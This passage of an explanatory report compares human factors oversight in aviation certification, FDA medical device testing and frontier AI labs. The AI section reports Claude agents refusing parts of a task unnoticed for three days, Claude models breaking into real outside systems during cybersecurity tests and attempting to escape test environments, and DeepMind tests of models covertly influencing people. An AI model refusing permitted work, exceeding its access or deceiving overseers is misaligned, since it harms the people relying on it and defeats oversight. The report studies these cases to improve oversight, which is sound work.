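The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once could affect pilots' responses. The crews on the three flights responded differently from one another, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB relied on preliminary accident reports and stressed when it published its recommendations that it had not analysed the pilots' actions, so its report does not establish how much the crews' mistakes contributed. But certification has to cover the pilots who will fly the aircraft,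 including those who make mistakes under pressure.

### Why the human factors rule did not catch the problem

Section 25.1302 seems well suited to a system like MCAS, since it requires equipment to behave predictably and work safely in combination. The FAA adopted the rule almost a year after Boeing applied to certify the MAX, but the aircraft's certification documents listed it without exceptions, which implied that it applied to the whole aircraft. JATR found that Boeing and the FAA had applied the rule only in part. Boeing did not identify MCAS as a system that had to comply, so nobody assessed it against the rule or designed human factors tests for it.

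One reason was that Boeing did not regard MCAS as new, partly because a military tanker based on the 767 already had a version of it. JATR thought MCAS should have counted as novel because its function and design on the MAX differed in important ways. Another reason was that the MAX was officially a modified 737, and certification of modified aircraft concentrates on the changes and the parts they affect. The angle-of-attack sensors had not changed, so this approach gave little reason to examine how a faulty sensor would interact with the new software.

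The FAA also knew too little about MCAS to correct this. Boeing's descriptions were scattered across several documents, some of which did not mention the low-speed extension. The FAA initially kept control of the safety documents related to MCAS but later delegated them to Boeing. During certification, information about MCAS was removed from the draft pilot manual, so the FAA board responsible for training could not judge what pilots needed to learn. JATR believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. The panel made that judgment in hindsight, though it had spent two weeks examining compliance records held by Boeing.

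### A hidden part of the safety case

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Boeing's case for MCAS relied on pilots much as it relied on the aircraft's hardware. If the pilots did not respond quickly and correctly, a mistaken activation could destroy the aircraft, and the "major" rating was wrong. But Boeing had no evidence that ordinary crews would respond this way while several other alerts were going off.

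The assumption was also hard for the regulator to see. The FAA received a summary of the hazard assessment, while the detailed analysis, including important assumptions, stayed in Boeing's internal documents. An official reading the summary could see that MCAS was rated a major hazard without learning how much the rating depended on the pilots. An AI developer's safety case has the same weakness if it relies on human oversight without specifying who will notice a problem and how quickly they must act.

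In 2002 a joint study by the FAA and the aviation industry had already found no methods for estimating how likely people were to make errors with a particular design. It concluded that the industry needed better ways to check its assumptions about how people respond to failures. In 2019 the NTSB thought suitable methods probably existed, but was concerned that they were still neither common nor required. Its seven recommendations to the FAA included reassessing the MAX and other airliners, accounting for all the alerts a failure could cause, developing validated ways to test assumptions about pilots, and developing cockpit systems that would show pilots which action to take first.

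### What the 2020 Act changed

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, a month after the FAA cleared the MAX to fly again. According to Elias, the Act requires manufacturers to have formal systems for managing safety risks and makes it unlawful to interfere with employees who do certification work for the FAA. It also orders the FAA to review its requirements and guidance on human factors in the cockpit. AVweb reported in *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act”* that the Act authorised more than $75 million over three years for the FAA to recruit and retain technical experts, including human factors specialists.

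The provision closest to the MCAS problem concerns pilots' response times. Abbott (2021), the FAA's chief adviser on flight deck human factors, explained in *FAA Human Factors and Systems Safety Activities* that the FAA may not certify a new or modified design unless the manufacturer has used realistic assumptions about how long pilots take to respond. But this restriction begins only after the FAA issues the regulations the Act requires. In February 2021 the agency was just starting to review research on how quickly pilots respond to alerts.

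The FAA has since carried out other parts of the Act, including a 2024 rule requiring manufacturers to have safety management systems. But in August 2026, the eCFR text of section 25.1302, the FAA's main rule on cockpit human factors, still cites only the original 2013 adoption and sets no standard for response times. The FAA also lists the 2013 circular as active, although JATR had recommended updating it to clarify how the rule applies to modified aircraft.

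The exclusion for errors of skill in manual flying also remains. A Department of Transportation committee had suggested that the FAA consider removing it, and Abbott included this advice in her notes. The committee also wanted the FAA to ensure that manufacturers systematically assess how pilots interact with automation that operates while they fly by hand, as MCAS did.

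## What role do human factors specialists have in approving medical devices?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must clear or approve most of the riskier kinds of medical device before a company can sell them. If a user's mistake could cause serious harm, the agency often expects the manufacturer to submit results from tests of the finished device with representative users. Manufacturers' human factors specialists help produce this evidence, and the FDA has its own Human Factors Team. A manufacturer that follows the FDA's advice watches people do every task in which a mistake could seriously hurt someone, whereas Boeing never tested its assumptions about pilots against a full MCAS failure on the 737 MAX.

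### Infusion pumps

An infusion pump delivers fluids such as drugs or nutrients into a patient's body at a rate that someone, often a nurse, programs. The FDA received about 56,000 reports of adverse events associated with these pumps from 2005 through 2009, according to its *White Paper* (2010). Occupational Health & Safety's *FDA Launches Initiative to Reduce Infusion Pump Risks* (2010) reported that these events included more than 500 deaths. Manufacturers carried out 87 recalls, 14 of them in the FDA's most serious class.

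Some of the faults were in software. On one pump, a fault called "key bounce" occasionally registered a single press of the zero key as two, so a nurse who typed 10 could enter 100. Other faults were in the interface. Some screens did not make clear whether to enter a patient's weight in pounds or kilograms. If a nurse entered 154 for a 154-pound (70-kilogram) patient on a pump that expected kilograms, any dose based on weight would more than double. Some alarms failed to sound when there was a problem, and others sounded when there was none. Pumps also had mechanical and electrical failures, including cracked housings, dead batteries and fires.

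A report does not prove that the pump caused the harm, and the FDA did not say how many of the 56,000 reports involved the interface rather than another part, such as the battery. The agency accepted that user error might explain some events but concluded that many came from poor design and engineering. Poor design could also lead users into errors, much as Fitts and Jones had argued about cockpits. The problems occurred across manufacturers, pump types and settings, so a few careless companies or hospitals could not account for them.

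The FDA had been dealing with infusion pumps case by case, and the same problems kept coming back. In 2010 it began what its head of devices called its first action across an entire class of devices, according to FDAnews' *FDA Targets Infusion Pumps in First Classwide Action* (2010). It asked manufacturers for detailed design information before clearance, and for validation tests suited to where people would use the pump, such as a hospital or a home. It warned that it might withhold clearance until it had inspected the factory. It also offered to check manufacturers' software for errors.

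The FDA's later summary, *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative*, reports that the agency successfully carried out these actions, but that does not establish that pumps harmed fewer patients. The pumps are therefore better evidence of why the FDA wanted human factors testing than of how well the testing works.

### From describing users to testing the finished device

The FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) sets out the method. The final version came four and a half years after the draft, which drew more than 600 comments, according to Moonan (2016), in *Final Device Human Factors Guidance*. The guidance is not binding, so a manufacturer can use another approach that satisfies the law. IEC 62366-1, an international standard, covers the same kind of work under the name "usability engineering", as the Johner Institute, a consultancy on device regulation,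 explains. The FDA treats that term and "human factors engineering" as interchangeable.

The aim is to prevent use errors. The FDA defines a use error as an action, or a failure to act, that differs from what the manufacturer expected of the user and leads to a result the user did not expect. The definition covers only errors that caused or could have caused harm, and excludes those caused solely by a device failure.

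The manufacturer begins by describing the users, where they will use the device, and everything they will see, hear or touch, including labels and training materials. People with diabetes may have damaged eyesight or numb fingers, which matters for the design of a blood glucose meter. A hospital room may be dark or noisy, or contain several models of the same device.

The manufacturer then analyzes what could go wrong, starting by breaking the use of the device into tasks. For a glucose meter, the FDA lists seven, from inserting the test strip to deciding what to do about the reading. For each task, the team asks what errors people might make and what harm could follow. It also looks for known problems in complaints, recalls and reports about similar devices.

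This analysis identifies the critical tasks, those that could cause serious harm if a user did them wrongly or not at all. Harm includes compromised medical care. The FDA puts more weight on how severe the harm could be than on how likely the error is, because the probability of a use error is very hard to determine and many errors are discovered only by watching people use the device. A manufacturer therefore can't easily leave out a dangerous task by arguing that mistakes will be rare.

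In early trials, called formative evaluations, people try mock-ups or prototypes while the design is still easy to change. The company's own employees can take part, and participants can say what they are thinking as they work.

The manufacturer then redesigns whatever caused trouble. The best remedy is to remove the hazard, for example with connectors that cannot fit the wrong port. If that isn't possible, the manufacturer can add protection such as an alarm or a guard. Warnings and training come last, because people forget what they learned and may not have the manual nearby.

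The validation test is stricter than the early trials. Representative users perform all the critical tasks with the final design, in realistic conditions. The manufacturer's employees can take part only in rare cases. Participants don't think aloud, because people don't normally do so at work. They get the same training, if any, as real users would. The FDA also wants a gap between training and testing, from about an hour to a day or more, so that participants have time to forget some of what they learned. Observers record use errors and "close calls", in which a user makes a mistake but recovers before it does harm. They interview participants afterwards, partly because people often don't notice their own errors.

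Finally, the manufacturer has to explain every remaining use error that could cause serious harm. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, three participants start flushing an infusion line before disconnecting it from the patient. Interviews show that the options on the screen confused them and two participants who had made no error. The manufacturer changes the screen and tests it again, and the error disappears. In another example, people testing a meter skip disinfecting a finger before pricking it because "that's just not how I do it". The FDA would accept this risk, since redesign would probably not change the habit and the meter's benefits outweigh the risk of infection. It does not accept a promise to fix the design in the next version, or a promise to add training without data showing that the training works.

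### What manufacturers have to submit

Since 2016 the FDA has wanted human factors data in applications for devices whose misuse could cause serious harm. But companies could not always tell which devices needed a validation test, according to Lenz (2026), in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*. On 29 May 2026 the FDA issued further guidance, which it began applying on 1 August. It sorts submissions into three categories:

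- Category 1 is for modified devices whose use has not changed. The manufacturer submits a conclusion and a short summary.
- Category 2 is for devices that have changed in some relevant way, or are new, but do not need a new test. The manufacturer explains why.
- Category 3 requires a full human factors report, including a validation test.

FDA staff gave three examples at a public briefing, *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026). Enlarging the reservoir of an implantable pump, without changing how doctors program it, is a category 2 change. Replacing the monochrome screen on the pump's programmer with a colour touchscreen is a category 3 change, because the interface is complex and has a history of use errors. A new single-use blood lancet involves critical tasks, but its manufacturer does not have to submit a test because the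 design is simple and similar to lancets already on sale.

The categories determine what a manufacturer submits, not what human factors work it should do. The FDA's quality rules incorporate another standard, ISO 13485, which includes usability among a design's requirements. The agency also recommends that manufacturers keep human factors records even if they don't submit them, and Lenz thinks inspectors may now look at these records more closely.

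In Lenz's experience, FDA reviewers expect to see the results of human factors studies and are likely to ask for them even if the manufacturer has concluded that it need not submit them. If serious use errors persist in those studies, the FDA considers the results unacceptable unless the manufacturer shows that it cannot practicably reduce the errors further and that the device's benefits outweigh the risk. The agency's power over sales therefore gives its human factors specialists more influence than their military counterparts have, since officials could leave the military specialists' warnings about Patriot out of a request to release software.

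### Why 15 participants?

The FDA recommends at least 15 participants in a validation test, or at least 15 from each user group if the device has distinct groups, such as nurses and patients.

Suppose that a confusing label would mislead 20% of users. The chance that all 15 participants avoid the problem is 0.8^15, or about 4%, so the chance that it appears at least once is about 96%. If the label would mislead only 5% of users, that chance falls to 1 − 0.95^15, or about 54%.

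Israelski, in *Basing Acceptance Criteria on Inferential Statistics versus Qualitative Analyses*, gives the general formula, 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the share of users affected and n is the number of participants. It produces these chances of seeing a problem at least once:

| Users affected | 5 participants | 15 participants | 50 participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 96% | Over 99% |
| 10% | 41% | 79% | 99% |
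| 5% | 23% | 54% | 92% |
| 1% | 5% | 14% | 39% |

Manufacturers use small groups for early trials, which look for common problems, and larger ones for validation. IEC 62366-2, a companion to the usability standard IEC 62366-1, suggests five to eight people for early trials and 15 per group for validation, according to Outsourced Pharma (2019).

The formula assumes that every participant has the same chance of encountering a problem and that the problems are independent. The FDA acknowledges that neither assumption is realistic. The FDA also relies on a 2003 study by Faulkner, in which 60 people with varying experience tested a piece of software. Random groups of 15 found 97% of the known problems on average, and never less than 90%. But these percentages leave out any problems that all 60 people missed. Faulkner also tested only one piece of software, and a pump with rarer or subtler problems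 could need many more participants.

A test of 15 people cannot establish that a device is safe for 99% of its users. Even if all 15 succeed, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 18%, because a device with that rate would still produce a perfect result about one time in 20. A manufacturer would need 299 participants to have a 95% chance of seeing an error that affects 1% of users. A validation test of AI oversight would have the same limitation.

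### Does the process reward paperwork?

Borsci, Macredie and colleagues argued in *How many testers are needed to assure the usability of medical devices?* (2014) that any fixed minimum number of testers could give manufacturers false confidence. A company could test a device with 15 people and report the problems found without knowing how many it had missed. Small companies often lack human factors expertise. The standards also describe a process without an objective end point, so a company can struggle to tell what testing or design changes the standards require.

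Borsci and colleagues proposed estimating the share of problems an average participant finds, and updating the estimate after each person takes the test. The manufacturer would stop testing when the group had probably found enough of the problems, perhaps 97% for a medical device. That takes 16 people if each finds 20% of the problems on average, and 34 if each finds 10%. The proposal is better suited to devices that differ in complexity, but the manufacturer still has to use the problems people found to estimate how many they missed.

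They also pointed to rising recalls, including 407 in the United States in the third quarter of 2012, 70% more than a year earlier. This is weak evidence against human factors testing, because companies recall devices for many reasons unrelated to users.

The FDA replies that 15 is a practical minimum and that the test is mainly meant to find and understand problems, not to measure how often they occur. Israelski, who was director of human factors at the drug company AbbVie, defended this approach because manufacturers had tried to game numerical targets. A company might set a goal that 90% of first-time users would program a pump in under five minutes, announce that it had met the goal, and never explain what happened to the people who failed, even if one of them had set a fatal dose. He added that tests with the statistical power of a clinical trial would need hundreds or thousands of participants.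 Israelski worked for a manufacturer that would have had to pay for such tests, but his point about targets still holds. Requiring an explanation for each failure is probably harder to game, although it depends on reviewers who can recognise a bad explanation.

Another criticism is that people may be more careful in a test than at work because they know someone is watching. The FDA tells manufacturers to reproduce dim lighting, distractions and competing alarms where these could affect use. When simulation isn't adequate, the agency recommends testing in real use. For example, a home dialysis machine that people can operate in a conference room may be harder to use in a house. Clinical trials do not entirely solve the problem, because participants often get different training and closer supervision than ordinary users.

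These measures help with lighting and noise but less with habits that take weeks to form. In another of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a user ignores a warning that a device is overheating because the device has given so many false alarms. A short test would reveal this problem only if it included enough false alarms to change how people responded. Otherwise the manufacturer would have to find it by watching experienced users or reading complaints after the product was on sale.

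### AI-enabled devices

At the July 2026 briefing, FDA staff said that no device is exempt from human factors work by definition, and that AI and adaptive algorithms are changing what counts as a complex interface. But one of their examples shows a weakness in applying the new categories to AI. A company improves the algorithm in software that detects gastrointestinal lesions, without changing the interface. This falls into category 1, so the company submits only a conclusion and a summary. Yet a change in how often the software misses lesions or raises false alarms could change how much doctors rely on it. The company can still test for this, but category 1 does not require it to submit a new validation test to the FDA.

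The FDA has begun to address AI more directly. Its *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft from January 2025, has an appendix on usability evaluation. In August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, asking for views on how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). The paper considers how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber, a business lobby whose members include AI developers, supported using both measures but asked the FDA to refine them.

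AI is among the FDA's priorities for new guidance in fiscal year 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Any such guidance will cover only products that legally count as medical devices. A frontier lab's coding agent does not legally count as one, so the lab can release it without showing the FDA how well users catch its mistakes.

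## How much human factors work is there at frontier AI labs?

No regulator requires frontier labs to do human factors work. The public evidence suggests that they do some anyway, mostly under other names, but that it has no established role in deciding whether a model is safe to release. This evidence is limited because labs publish little about how their own staff oversee AI.

### A judgment from 2023

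*Managing the risks of artificial general intelligence* (Salmon, Baber and colleagues, 2023) found little evidence that human factors was influencing the development of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as broadly capable as a person. Its ten authors, most of them human factors professors, each answered questions about what the main risks were, which human factors concepts mattered, and how the field could help. One author, Catherine Burns, worried that the field was already behind and had no part in the conversation.

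The ten did not survey the labs or count their staff, so the paper records what well-informed outsiders could see. They would probably have noticed if labs had been hiring many of their colleagues, but they could not have known about unpublished work. They also wanted a larger role for their own field. Since the paper came out in May 2023, the labs have grown and published far more about safety, so its finding needs checking against newer evidence.

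### What the labs' safety policies require

Several frontier labs publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards they plan to use. A lab that took human factors seriously might use its framework to limit how many alerts an analyst handles in a shift, set a minimum share of real problems that reviewers must catch, or name someone qualified to test how well reviewers perform.

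The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July does none of these things, although it relies on people in several places. It recommends code review and monitoring to stop AI models from sabotaging a developer's work. Once AI can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, Anthropic plans to take an "eyes on everything" approach, keeping logs of all critical development work and using AI to search them for problems. Someone would still have to judge what the AI found. The policy does not say how many findings that person could handle, or how Anthropic would know if they were missing the important ones.

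Anthropic also promises a Risk Report every three to six months, which must discuss how effective its safeguards are. A Risk Report could include tests of human reviewers, but the policy does not require them. The February 2026 report has sections on monitoring Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, on monitoring proposed code changes, and on how the company responds. Outsiders who review these reports must have significant experience with tests of dangerous AI capabilities and behaviour, but the policy does not require any of them to know about human performance.

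OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes closer to human factors engineering. An appendix gives examples of evidence that a safeguard works. For software that monitors an AI agent and flags dangerous actions without blocking them, OpenAI could cite studies in which users with the relevant expertise reliably understood the flags and acted on them before significant harm occurred. Such a study is close to a validation test for a medical device, because it involves suitable users and a specific task and defines failure by its consequences. The appendix also suggests measuring how many harmful cases each review mechanism catches, how many of its alarms are correct, and whether human monitoring teams meet response-time targets.

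OpenAI warns that this list of examples is not definitive and that many of the techniques need further research, so it can release a model without doing any such study. The same version of the framework gave lower priority to safety drills, in favour of continually attacking the safeguards and assessing how well they work. Attacks can test staff as well as software, but a drill shows more directly whether the people on duty know what to do and how long they take to do it.

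OpenAI (2026) still uses the framework and in May described it as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, while publishing a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on its legal duties in California and the European Union. The *Frontier Governance Framework* defines loss of control partly as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A human factors engineer would want to measure how quickly OpenAI's staff notice a problem, because that partly determines whether they could shut down a model in time.

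OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies do not show what Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI require. DeepMind's framework sets capability thresholds for misuse, AI research and misalignment, and OpenAI drew partly on Meta's framework when it chose criteria for which capabilities to track. Both facts concern the capabilities of models, not of the people monitoring them. Even a complete comparison of the five labs' documents could not establish that human factors work is absent, because a lab may study its reviewers without mentioning it in a framework.

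### What happened when people were supposed to be watching

Some of Anthropic's incidents in 2026 suggest that human performance deserves more attention than it gets in the company's policy. In one case, Claude agents refused to do parts of a task and the human operators did not notice until a manual review three days later, according to a summary of Anthropic's report carried by the trading platform Webull. The operators were apparently nearby, but they were watching high-level metrics, which kept rising, rather than the details of the agents' work. This looks like what human factors engineers call poor situation awareness. The refusals were not an emergency, but operators watching the same metrics might also have missed something more dangerous.

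In another case, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office asked whether anyone at Anthropic or the security company Irregular had seen unusual network traffic before 23 July, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs. The letter repeated an earlier question that Anthropic's first reply had not addressed. The lack of an answer does not prove that nobody had the job. But an organisation that has designed its oversight around people should be able to say quickly who was responsible, because it would have to assign the task before considering how well someone could do it.

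Anthropic's response included a change that many human factors engineers would probably approve of. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier (a program that sorts activity into categories) that checks for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and then alerts a person, so the immediate protection does not depend on how fast that person reacts. People still have to investigate the alert, and the classifier does not help them with attempts it misses.

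### Staff and vacancies

Public staff figures for the labs do not separate out human factors specialists. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, argued that the labs' investment in safety roles was tiny compared with their spending on more powerful systems. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives her estimate as roughly 373 people working full-time on safety, out of more than 11,000 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of the workforce. The 373 include about 200 people at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

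These people do all kinds of safety work, most of which probably has nothing to do with how people oversee AI. Human factors specialists could also work in product or hardware teams that Olson did not count, so the figure is not an upper limit on their number.

Job listings have similar problems. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, examined the roles open at the same four companies in early March. Sales and related work made up 31% of Anthropic's openings and 28% of OpenAI's, while research made up 12% and 7%. They did not count human factors jobs separately, so their figures show the companies' hiring priorities but not whether any openings were for human factors specialists.

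Their findings show why a search for the job title could mislead. OpenAI had 15 openings for a consumer device, apparently portable and fitted with a camera, and seven in robotics. Google DeepMind had nine in robotics and two for augmented reality glasses. Companies that build such products have reason to hire human factors engineers, who might study whether the glasses are comfortable or whether someone can stop a robot safely. A lab could employ several of them and still have nobody studying whether analysts miss dangerous alerts. User researchers on a coding product are harder to classify, since some may study whether people read permission prompts.

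Some of the people who oversee AI may not appear in a lab's staff figures. xAI had 27 openings for human data work, which includes labelling training data. Denain and Hutcheson found no dedicated labelling roles at the other three companies and noted that labs other than xAI tend to outsource this work or keep the hiring less visible. If a contractor employs these workers, it may also control their hours, pace and breaks, which are among the first things a human factors engineer would examine.

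Even a perfect count of vacancies would be weak evidence of how much human factors work the labs do. Denain and Hutcheson point out that a listing describes a job a company wants to fill, not the staff it already has, and that one listing might lead to ten hires or none. A fully staffed team would have no vacancies, and someone with a doctorate in human factors might work under the title "research scientist". The available figures are consistent with a near absence of human factors work, but they cannot confirm it.

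### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

An external review of a published Google DeepMind safety case shows in more detail how a lab reasons about human oversight. In the safety case, DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm through scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, assessed it with a method developed for safety-critical systems. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months.

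DeepMind argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it was as stealthy as the most skilled humans and had basic situational awareness. Situational awareness here means the model's knowledge of itself and its surroundings, not an operator's knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on tests of both abilities, so DeepMind concluded that it could not cause such harm.

The argument depends on human oversight because a model needs stealth only if it is being overseen. DeepMind reasoned that companies' ordinary oversight of employees has stopped all but the most skilled from sabotaging or taking over the company. An AI model under comparable oversight would therefore need comparable skill to escape notice. Under weaker oversight, a less skilled model could succeed, so poor results on stealth tests would be less reassuring.

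Barrett and colleagues objected that DeepMind had not specified this oversight. In its safety case, DeepMind did not say who would review the model's work, who could approve its actions, how quickly anyone could intervene, or how staff would report a problem or shut the model down. The safety case covered "internal deployment", but DeepMind did not make clear whether this meant its own staff or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. It also did not say how many copies of the model would run at once, or what they could do without approval. A human factors engineer would need all these details before estimating anyone's workload.

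DeepMind labelled its evidence for the claim about employees "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of reasoning by analogy and offered counterexamples. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused losses estimated at $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In both cases ordinary controls let the bad change through, so no stealth was needed.

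The counterexamples are useful but not decisive. The reviewers defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties, and Knight Capital lost less than $500 million. CrowdStrike's failure meets their definition, but it might not meet the one DeepMind used in other work, which was an incident serious enough to "significantly harm humanity". Both cases were also accidents, so they show that oversight can miss a harmful change, but not how well it handles deliberate sabotage.

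A stronger objection to comparing AI models with employees is that models can work much faster, run in many copies that may all make the same mistake, and produce more than people can realistically read. The reviewers expected commercial pressure to weaken oversight further as companies came to trust their models and relaxed permission checks to save time. They also said human review could fail because of automation bias, tiredness from too many alerts, time pressure or manipulation by the model. Most of these are standard subjects of human factors research, but the safety case included no measurements of them for the staff it relied on.

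DeepMind had anticipated part of this, acknowledging in its paper that oversight of AI might be weaker than oversight of people, especially if models wrote large volumes of code, and that economic incentives might discourage stronger controls. Barrett and colleagues praised the paper for being unusually explicit about its argument and some of its weaknesses, but DeepMind did not explain why the remaining risk was acceptable.

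The problem resembles Boeing's assessment of MCAS, which assumed without good evidence that pilots would respond quickly. Unlike Boeing, DeepMind published its assumption, so outsiders could criticise it. It is unclear how much the flaw mattered in practice. Barrett and colleagues had little contact with DeepMind and could not tell whether it had used the safety case to decide on deployment or meant it only as research. DeepMind may also have had detailed oversight procedures that it did not publish. The review shows that the published argument did not justify its reliance on people, but it does not show that DeepMind's staff were overseeing Gemini badly.

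The reviewers recommended that developers describe who uses a model, what it can do without approval and which controls apply, and give evidence that those controls operated. They noted that safety-critical industries require proof that people in safety roles are competent, and that AI safety evaluation has no comparable system.

### Human factors work under other names

Labs have nevertheless run experiments that resemble human factors work. One of DeepMind's tests for the safety case measured whether AI models could covertly influence people's decisions. According to Barrett and colleagues, the models succeeded without detection in 35% to 56% of cases. The reviewers thought the result might reflect the models' persuasiveness, weak oversight or time pressure on the users, as well as stealth. This uncertainty makes the result less useful for DeepMind's argument but more interesting for human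 factors, since varying the time available could show how much of the failure came from time pressure.

In 2024 an OpenAI team led by Nat McAleese compared how well contractors, an AI critic, and contractors using the critic reviewed AI-written code. Contractors using the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer nonexistent bugs. Counting both misses and false alarms is standard practice in human factors. But people in such experiments usually see errors far more often than a reviewer would at work, so the results provide little evidence about the vigilance decrement. Experiments on permission prompts and on analysts' trust in AI agents use similar methods.

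Microsoft has done comparable work on product design. In 2019 its researchers, led by Saleema Amershi, published 18 guidelines for how AI systems should interact with people, including advice on what to do when the system is wrong. They had 49 design practitioners check the guidelines against 20 AI products to see whether they were clear and relevant. The study did not test whether following the guidelines prevented harm.

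The British government's AI Security Institute has taken an interest in safety cases and human judgment. Geoffrey Irving, now its chief scientist, and Amanda Askell argued in 2019, when both worked at OpenAI, that AI safety needed social scientists to study how well people judge AI systems' arguments. The institute's Alignment Project, which funds outside research, includes cognitive science among its subjects.

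This work shows that frontier AI labs use some human factors methods, at least in research. It is unclear whether they employ many trained specialists to oversee AI. There is better evidence about how much authority human factors findings have, because OpenAI and Anthropic publish their rules for making decisions, and neither set of rules gives these findings any special weight.

### Who can act on the results

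At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model and makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone they appoint, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the safety policy, decide whether a Risk Report is adequate and how to proceed with development and release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report if a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' AI already poses similar risks.

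If a specialist at either company found that reviewers were missing dangerous actions, they could therefore stop a release only by persuading the company's leaders or board. Military specialists have no veto either, but in aviation and medicine an outside regulator can reject the evidence.

| Field | What requires the work | When it happens | What evidence is produced | Who can refuse approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
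| Defence | Federal law, department policy and the terms of contracts | From early planning through testing, though officials can waive or tailor parts of it | Analyses of tasks and workload, trials with users and operational tests | The official who decides whether a programme enters its next phase |
| Aviation | Certification rules, including a specific rule on cockpit equipment | During design and before certification | Statements of similarity, analyses, and evaluations or tests in simulators and aircraft | The FAA |
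| Medical devices | Quality rules and the FDA's review of devices whose misuse could cause serious harm | During design, with any validation test on the finished device before sale | Analyses of use errors, early trials and, for some devices, a validation test with representative users | The FDA |
| Frontier labs | No specific human factors requirement in Anthropic's policy; optional examples in OpenAI's | At no fixed stage | Occasional experiments with reviewers, alongside tests of models and safeguards | Company leaders and, in some cases, the board or a company trust |

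## Why do the labs have so few human factors specialists?

No frontier lab appears to have publicly confirmed that it employs few human factors specialists, or explained why. So the best way to judge an explanation is to check what else it predicts. For example, if labs skip this work only because no law requires it, they should also skip other safety work that no law requires. Six explanations are plausible, and several could be true at once.

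### No rule compels the work

Manufacturers of aircraft and medical devices employ human factors specialists partly because a regulator can reject an application that lacks human factors evidence. AI labs may employ few because nobody can reject a model on those grounds. If that explanation is right, AI laws would not require testing of the people who oversee AI. Such a requirement, if one exists, is most likely to be in the European Union's AI Act, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, or a California law known as SB 53.

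Article 14 of the AI Act comes closest. It requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*). The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias.

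People who are aware of a bias may still fail to resist it. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that a company will put a paragraph about automation bias in the manual and consider its duty done. They argue that this would be a misreading of Article 14, which requires oversight to be effective, because nobody can know whether a measure is effective without assessing it. Their reading is sensible, but Article 14 itself contains no test and no minimum share of errors that people must catch. Its most specific provision covers remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border control. The provision doesn't specify how accurate these reviewers must be.

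The Act also requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to enable overseers to be aware of automation bias, though the provider controls only some of its causes. The bias also depends on tiredness, workload and training, which the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, largely controls. Laux and Ruschemeier think deployers probably share the duty, because another article requires them to choose competent overseers and support them.

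Enforcement would be difficult either way. One bad decision rarely proves bias, repeating the situation as an experiment would be expensive, and there is no standardised test. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who might examine the time stamps on decisions for signs that reviewers had stopped paying attention. That would give psychologists work after something had gone wrong rather than during design.

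Much of what frontier labs do falls outside Article 14. The Act treats a system as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if people use it in sensitive areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. The European Commission has estimated that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. A coding agent doing ordinary software work usually wouldn't count as high-risk, and neither would a lab's process for reviewing alerts about that agent.

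Article 14 has also not taken effect yet. The rules for sensitive uses start on 2 December 2027 and those for regulated products on 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The EU agreed to the delay in May 2026, partly because technical standards were not ready. Raposo, who considers the Act too demanding, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the amendment delaying the rules was largely cosmetic and only bought time. Until the new dates, Article 14 can influence labs only through their preparations for it.

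The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to comply. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and other independent experts led the drafting of its chapter on safety and security, which the European Commission describes as relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. The chapter lists 37 possible sources of risk, including "level of human oversight", but none of its eight examples of safety mitigations mentions a human reviewer.

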